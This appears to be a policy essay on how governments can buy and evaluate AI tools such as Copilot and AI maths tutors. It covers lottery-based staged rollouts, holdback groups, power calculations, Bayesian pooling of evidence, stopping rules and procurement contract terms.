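Ofsted, England's schools inspectorate, headed its 2025 study of schools and colleges that had adopted AI early "the biggest risk is doing nothing". The argument for this view is serious. Staff and pupils are using AI anyway, often without guidance. Organisations take time to learn how to use a new tool, so those that start late will also benefit late. If HMRC's estimate that each user saves an hour a week is right, keeping 32,000 licence holders waiting for a year would also lose about 1.4 million hours.

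The low price strengthens the argument. The Australian Treasury put the break-even point for a licence at 13 minutes saved a week. An official who sees a one in four chance of saving a useful hour a week should expect to gain 15 minutes on average, which is enough to justify buying the licence. The same reasoning could not have justified a $200 laptop with a one in four chance of slightly raising a child's scores, especially when cheap alternatives were available.

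But Negroponte also argued that waiting was the greater risk, and his laptops did not raise test scores in Peru. An organisation learns little from adopting early unless someone records the results, as England's rush to buy whiteboards showed. Ofsted's choice to study early adopters also limits what their experience can prove, because the study did not cover schools that had tried AI and given up, or had sensibly decided against it.

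Doing nothing is also not the only alternative to buying for everyone. A tax office can give an assistant to some staff this year and others next year. The expected-value argument works for drafting internal emails, where the worst likely outcome is a wasted subscription. It fails for decisions about patients and claimants, because they are harmed by the errors while the organisation saves the time.

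### Evidence for buying and evidence for regulating

Governments may have reason to require stronger evidence before buying AI than before regulating it. Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that a high standard of proof for regulation leads governments to neglect some risks, because the available evidence is uneven. Companies choose what to disclose, some harms are much easier to measure than others, and new kinds of harm have no record to study. They also point out that tobacco and fossil fuel companies used calls for more research to delay regulation.

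They argue that regulation should first aim to produce the missing evidence. They list 15 measures, including registers of AI models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. Most of these would require companies to disclose what they know. A government can reasonably ask for a list of a model's failures without first proving that the model is dangerous.

As a buyer, NHS England can create the evidence it needs by giving Copilot to some staff and comparing their work with that of others, and public money is at risk only if it decides to spend it. A regulator often cannot run such a test, and the people who would be harmed by waiting may have no say. So it is consistent to ask a health service for evidence that an assistant works before it buys half a million licences, and to require the supplier to report errors before anyone knows how common they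 are.

The objection is that rules also do harm. Delaying a good diagnostic tool harms patients, and paperwork that a large company can handle would put a small one out of business. The objection is strongest against bans and long approval procedures, which need evidence that they prevent enough harm to justify the lost benefits. Los Angeles's moratorium on pupils' use of AI is that kind of rule, and the argument of Casper and his colleagues does not justify it. The objection is much weaker against a duty to report incidents, which is a small burden and also helps the buyer. A health service that is paying for 505,000 licences can write that duty into its own contract without waiting for a law.

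## Ways to introduce a technology while measuring its effect

Governments rarely deliver a large purchase all at once, so some pupils have a technology while others are still waiting. Turkey spent years handing out its tablets, and schools in England may wait until the end of 2027 for AI tutors. In most of the school programmes, officials set the order by region, convenience or political promise. If they had set the order by lottery, as Peru's ministry did for some rural schools, the schools still waiting would have been a comparison group at almost no extra cost.

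### Supplying schools in an order set by lottery

In a staged rollout, a ministry supplies schools in waves and compares those that have the technology with those still waiting. The ministry lists all the schools due to receive the technology, groups them by region, size and past results, and assigns the schools in each group to waves by lottery. It then publishes the order, the dates and the tests it will use. At the end of every year it tests pupils in all the schools, including those still waiting. Researchers call this a stepped-wedge trial because the number of supplied schools rises in steps.

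The groups don't have to be the same size. Peru's government chose two-thirds of the schools in its first draw, which widened the margin of error by only about 6% compared with an even split.

The comparison ends when the last wave of schools receives the technology, so the ministry cannot measure effects that take longer than the wait to appear. Schools that know their turn is coming may also put off buying something else that would have helped. This would lower their results and make the technology look better than it is.

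### Holding a small group back

When software can reach every user on the same day, a ministry can give it to almost everyone and choose a small group by lottery to wait until a fixed date. NHS England could have held back 5,000 of the 505,000 staff due to receive Copilot, about 1%, for a year. It could then have detected an effect of about 0.04 standard deviations on anything it records for all staff, such as overtime. Because colleagues share drafts and tips, holding back whole teams would be safer, but it would take more people to detect the same effect.

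Schools are a harder case because there are fewer of them. If a ministry withheld the technology from 40 of 400 schools and adjusted for pupils' earlier scores, it could reliably detect a gain of about 0.13 standard deviations in one year. But the comparison can continue after every other school has the technology, long enough to show whether a gain lasts.

A long wait needs a stronger justification than a short one, and schools may not tolerate it. English schools bought whiteboards with their own money while researchers were looking for classes without them. A ministry could give the waiting schools the cost of the tool to spend as they like. This is fairer, and it makes the trial a useful test of whether the tool does better than whatever head teachers would buy with the same money.

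### Encouraging some people to use a tool that everyone has

Many pupils and officials already have a chatbot, so nobody can withhold it. Researchers can still draw lots for encouragement to use it, such as a training course, weekly reminders or a timetabled session. They record how many people use the tool in both groups, test everyone without it, and rearrange the formula used earlier for comparison groups that have AI:

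effect on a user = difference in scores ÷ difference in the share using the tool

If 60% of pupils use a tutor in the encouraged schools and 20% in the others, and the encouraged schools score 0.04 SD higher, the effect on a user is 0.04 divided by the 0.40 difference in use, or 0.10 SD.

No one loses anything in this design, but it works only if the encouragement raises use substantially. With 400 schools, half of them encouraged, researchers can detect a difference in scores of about 0.08 SD. If encouragement raises use by 40 percentage points, they can detect an effect on users of about 0.19 SD. If it raises use by only 8 points, about the share of South Korean pupils who opened their AI textbooks on more than ten days, the effect would have to be about 1 SD to be detected, which is unlikely for any school programme.

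The calculation also assumes that encouragement affects scores only through the tool. A training course that also made teachers better at explaining fractions would break that assumption. The estimate applies only to people who used the tool because of the encouragement. Those who would have used it anyway may benefit more or less.

### Short trials as models change

A yearly test is too slow to evaluate an AI tutor whose supplier replaces the underlying model every few months. A ministry can instead keep a standing panel of schools and, whenever a new version appears, randomly assign half the pupils in each class to it and half to the old one for a few weeks. All the pupils then take a supervised test without the tool, and another a month later. Because each class uses both versions, 2,000 pupils are enough to detect a difference of about 0.08 standard deviations.

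The Tony Blair Institute's *Generation Ready* proposes a permanent national network of this kind, linking schools, developers and researchers. The government and the Education Endowment Foundation are already setting up a similar testbed in England. It will cost £24 million and involve more than 1,000 schools and colleges, according to Leaton Gray's *AI is exposing the limits of education's 'what works' obsession* (2026). The Department for Education's *Approaches to developing the education technology (EdTech) impact testbed* (2025) describes such a testbed as infrastructure for hosting individual studies, so researchers should not have to recruit schools again for each product.

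Cripps, Gales and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Adaptive Trials for Social Policy*, propose going further and using Bayesian adaptive trials as a general framework for evaluating social policy. In an adaptive trial, researchers change the design as results arrive, for example by dropping the weakest of several tutors and moving its pupils to the others. "Bayesian" refers to the way they combine old and new evidence. Each estimate has a weight w, equal to one divided by the square of its standard error:

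combined estimate = (w₁ × old estimate + w₂ × new estimate) ÷ (w₁ + w₂)

Suppose a trial of last year's model found a gain of 0.10 SD with a standard error of 0.05, and a trial of this year's model found a gain of 0.02 SD with a standard error of 0.03. If researchers weight each result by the inverse of its squared standard error, the weights are 400 and about 1,111, and the combined estimate is 0.04 SD. But last year's model is no longer on sale. If researchers double its standard error to allow for that, its weight falls to 100 and the combined estimate to 0.03 SD. How much to discount old evidence is a judgement, so they should decide this before they see the new result.

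Short trials are good for comparing versions of a technology but cannot show whether a gain lasts. Adaptive trials also need outcomes that arrive quickly, which annual exams do not provide.

### An AI tutor for 400 schools

Suppose a ministry plans to supply an AI mathematics tutor to 400 secondary schools for 14- and 15-year-olds who are behind in the subject. Pupils will use it for an hour a week in supervised sessions. The ministry randomly assigns the schools to four waves of 100 and supplies one wave each September. Only this year group uses the tutor, so a new set of pupils starts every year.

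In June the ministry tests 25 pupils in every school. It picks them at random from those whose scores before the programme began made them eligible, and tests them whether or not they used the tutor. If schools chose the pupils, schools with the tutor might put forward their keenest users.

| Year | Schools with the tutor | Schools waiting | Smallest gain reliably detected | Margin of error (95%) |
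|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 300 | 0.09 SD | ±0.06 SD |
| 2 | 200 | 200 | 0.08 SD | ±0.05 SD |
| 3 | 300 | 100 | 0.09 SD | ±0.06 SD |
| Years 1–3 combined | – | – | 0.05 SD | ±0.04 SD |
| 4 | 400 | 0 | No comparison | – |

These figures are adjusted for earlier scores, using the same assumptions as the calculations for the Thai and Turkish pilots. The combined figure also assumes that the tutor has the same effect every year. Teachers may get better at using it, so in the second year the ministry should compare the first wave with the second. With 100 schools in each, it could detect a difference of about 0.11 SD. The comparison would set a date for testing the common claim that teachers need more time.

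**Outcomes.** The programme's future depends on how well pupils perform without the tutor, which the June paper test measures. Practice scores are not a substitute, because gains made with AI tools do not reliably carry over to work without them, as the Learning Agency's *Guidelines for the Safe and Responsible Use of AI in Ed Tech* (2026) also note.

A year later the same pupils sit the national exam at 16, which shows whether any gain has lasted. Pupils in a waiting school move up a year before their school gets the tutor, so they never use it and the exam comparison remains valid. That comparison continues into the fourth year, when the previous year's pupils take the exam. The ministry also records log-ins, asks pupils in all 400 schools what other AI they use, and reports results separately for poor pupils and those with special needs. It chooses the June test as the deciding outcome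 in advance, to guard against chance findings.

**Smallest worthwhile gain.** The Tennessee sessions with Khanmigo cost at most about $25 for each gain of 0.10 SD. If the ministry will pay no more than that, and its tutor costs $20 per pupil per year (again leaving out computers and staff), the tutor has to raise scores by at least 0.08 SD. A smaller gain may be real, but the ministry would get more from spending the money elsewhere.

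**Stopping rule.** Before the draw, the ministry publishes what it will do with each result:

- After the first year, it cancels the second wave if the whole 95% interval lies below zero, meaning an estimate of about −0.06 SD or worse.
- After the second year, it stops supplying schools and lets the subscriptions lapse if the whole interval lies below 0.08 SD, meaning an estimate below about 0.026 SD.
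- After the third year, it sets the price it will pay from the combined estimate. A gain of 0.06 SD would justify $15 per pupil, and the fourth wave gets the tutor only if the supplier accepts.

If the tutor has no effect, the second-year rule stops it about four times in five. If the tutor raises scores by exactly 0.08 SD, the rule wrongly stops it about one time in 40. Without a rule, officials would be tempted to look at the results every June and announce an effect the first time one was statistically significant. Over three years, this would raise the chance of a false finding from 5% to about 11%.

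Results from June have to reach the ministry before it supplies the next wave of schools in September. Researchers can meet that timetable if they prepare the analysis in advance, and the ministry can act on the results if it can still cancel any orders for the next wave.

### If waiting schools get the tutor early

Heads of waiting schools will complain. Suppose that at the start of the second year the ministry gives in and provides the tutor to 100 of the 200 schools that should still be waiting. The tutor raises scores by 0.08 SD, but half the comparison schools now have the same gain, so the measured difference falls to 0.04 SD while the margin of error stays the same. The chance of detecting the effect drops from about 80% to 30%, and the stopping rule would now cancel a worthwhile tutor about three times in ten. Restoring the original chance of detection would take four times as many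 schools.

Researchers could exclude the 100 schools that got the tutor before their turn, but only if the ministry had chosen those schools by lottery. Otherwise the comparison group would probably lose the schools with the most energetic heads, and the tutor would look more effective than it is.

In Peru, supplying waiting schools early did less damage, probably shrinking the estimated effect by only about an eighth. A ministry can give waiting schools access to software in an afternoon, so the temptation to do so early is greater and the comparison can disappear much faster.

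### Official rules in England and South Korea

England's Department for Education admits in its *Evaluation Strategy 2025-2029* (2025) that its policies "are rarely piloted". It wants to pilot more of them, and now puts each proposed pilot through three stages. Officials must first state the problem, why they have chosen this policy, and which decision the pilot will inform. They then apply four tests:

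- Feasibility: do they understand the delivery system and the practicalities of the pilot?
- Plausibility: can they measure the outcomes robustly, and is there time for the policy to change them?
- Expertise: can the analysts run a robust trial?
- Testability: will the sample be large enough to support conclusions?

Only then do they plan the method, timing, ethics and data in detail.

Thailand's five-school pilot would have failed at least two of these checks, because it was too small and the decision it could have informed had already been made. The Department for Education's own plan for AI tutors is harder to judge, because its delivery date is already set. The department says it has chosen eight developers to design tools with teachers, so trials can still help decide which tools reach schools. They would inform the decision on whether to supply AI tutors at all only if the department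 were willing to supply none.

The strategy sorts pilots into three types. An efficacy pilot tries a policy on part of the population, sometimes under ideal conditions. An effectiveness pilot tries the full policy for a limited time under normal conditions. "Test and learn" means refining delivery gradually, often just before a rollout. The strategy lists the stepped wedge as one way to do this, but says that test and learn provides no evidence of impact. That is reasonable if officials keep changing the programme between waves, because nobody can then tell which version produced the result, but it is wrong for a staged rollout with a lottery and fixed tests. Officials who took the classification literally might reject the easiest trial available to them.

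On 24 September 2026 the Department for Education published more specific advice, *Evidence-informed policymaking and fast-changing technology* (2026). It sets out eight principles for cases where technology changes faster than research can give definitive answers. The principles come from a working group of the department's Science Advisory Council, a body of independent experts. The council's chair, the physicist Athene Donald, writes in *AI and Inequalities in Schools* (2026) that they help policymakers combine different sources of evidence, assess the limits of each and update their view as findings arrive. The council calls this process Bayesian Evidence Accumulation, and its aim is to judge whether a product is safe, works and protects children's rights. Donald adds that officials must always ask whether software helps long-term learning, and whether it works differently for pupils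 at greater risk of disadvantage.

Accumulating evidence makes sense when products change quickly, but the weights in the Bayesian formula account only for chance errors. If most of the studies are short, come from suppliers or test pupils while they still have the tool, combining them will give a precise answer with the same bias. The 39 favourable meta-analyses of AI in education show how easily this can happen. A few well-designed trials would add more than many weak ones.

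After South Korea's AI textbooks failed, the state auditor asked the education ministry to pilot new types of textbook to verify that they work and find their problems, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI Digital Textbook Pushed Forward Without Feedback or Pilot Program*. The auditor also asked the ministry to set technical standards before publishers submit products, and to estimate costs properly and consult when local education budgets have to pay.

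The auditor's request for pilots is the least demanding because it did not include a comparison group. The ministry could meet it by having teachers run checks for another month and still not know whether pupils learned more.

### Contract terms that protect an evaluation

A ministry has the most influence over a supplier before signing a contract. The EDDS Institute, in written evidence to the UK parliament, says that certification schemes and procurement rely heavily on vendors' own documents, with little independent checking of how products behave. England's product standards for AI tools partly address this by requiring suppliers to be honest about their evidence and to log what pupils see, according to *Safe and effective use of generative AI in education*, a summary by the tutoring company Third Space Learning. If a ministry wants to evaluate a tool, the contract also needs terms for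 the evaluation.

**Usage data.** The supplier should regularly give the ministry records of which pupils used the tool, when, for how long and in which version, coded so that the ministry can match them to test scores. Without Khanmigo's message records, the Tennessee researchers would not have learned that most pupils ignored it. Children's messages are sensitive, so researchers should mostly work with counts and read only a sample of conversations under strict rules. The contract should also bar the supplier from blocking publication of the findings.

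**Notice of model changes.** The supplier should announce any change to the model some weeks ahead and, where it can, keep the old version running until the June test. Many tutoring companies rent their models from firms such as OpenAI or Google, which withdraw old models on their own schedule, so the supplier may be unable to avoid a change before the test. In that case, it could give the new version to half the pupils, chosen by lottery, as a short trial.

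**Short terms and exit.** Each contract period should end soon after an evaluation result is due, with the renewal price agreed at the start. Mexico's five-year whiteboard leases had no such break. Schools that leave should be able to take pupils' work with them in a usable format, and the supplier should then delete its copies.

Suppliers will charge more for short contracts. In the example, the four waves would use a total of 1,000 yearly school subscriptions, but only 300 if the ministry stopped after the second year. If the ministry thinks the tutor has an even chance of being useless, it could pay up to about 40% more per subscription for the right to stop and still break even. Suppliers also need protection from the kind of reversal that South Korean publishers suffered. A fair contract would guarantee the first 100 schools and state that the other 300 depend on results.

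### Delay, fairness and transfer

Critics often say that trials take too long. Supplying all 400 schools at once would give 1,600 school-years of use over four years, and the waves give 1,000. If the tutor works, pupils lose the benefit of those 600 school-years, though the loss is smaller if the ministry could not have supplied every school at once anyway. The loss also depends on how far the tutor's benefits exceed its cost. To limit it if the benefits are large, the ministry can add a rule to supply all the remaining schools immediately if the first-year estimate exceeds about 0.14 SD, which would put the whole interval above 0.08. Short trials are better for decisions that cannot wait a year. The UK Cabinet Office has said in its evaluation strategy for 2026–2030 that it will promote test and learn and adaptive evaluation for fast-moving policies.

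Waiting is unfair only if the tool helps, and in the Turkish trial, pupils without AI did better in the exam than those given an ordinary chat window. When a tool is scarce, a lottery is fairer than letting the best-connected schools go first.

A school in the fourth wave gets the tutor three years late, but a pupil who is 15 there in the first year never gets it. The ministry can offset this by giving waiting schools something else of similar value. It should not delay technology whose benefit is already clear, such as software that reads text aloud to a blind pupil.

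Results may also not carry over to other places and products. POST, the UK parliament's science and technology office, notes that the effects of AI feedback tools vary considerably with pupils' age, the subject and how teachers use them. This is a good argument for a staged rollout, which measures a tool under ordinary conditions in the schools that will use it. The results still apply only to schools like those in the draw. If the 400 schools volunteered, the ministry cannot assume the same gain in schools that did not. Drawing the 400 at random from all eligible schools would solve this, if the schools agreed to take part.

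Leaton Gray, an education researcher, makes a more basic objection that AI is becoming part of the infrastructure of childhood, and that trials of products cannot show what happens to children's development when they no longer need to do a task themselves. She also points out that choosing what to measure is never neutral. A ministry can partly answer her by measuring more, for instance by testing three years later whether pupils can write an argument without help. But a lottery among schools cannot measure the effect of a change that reaches every child at once.
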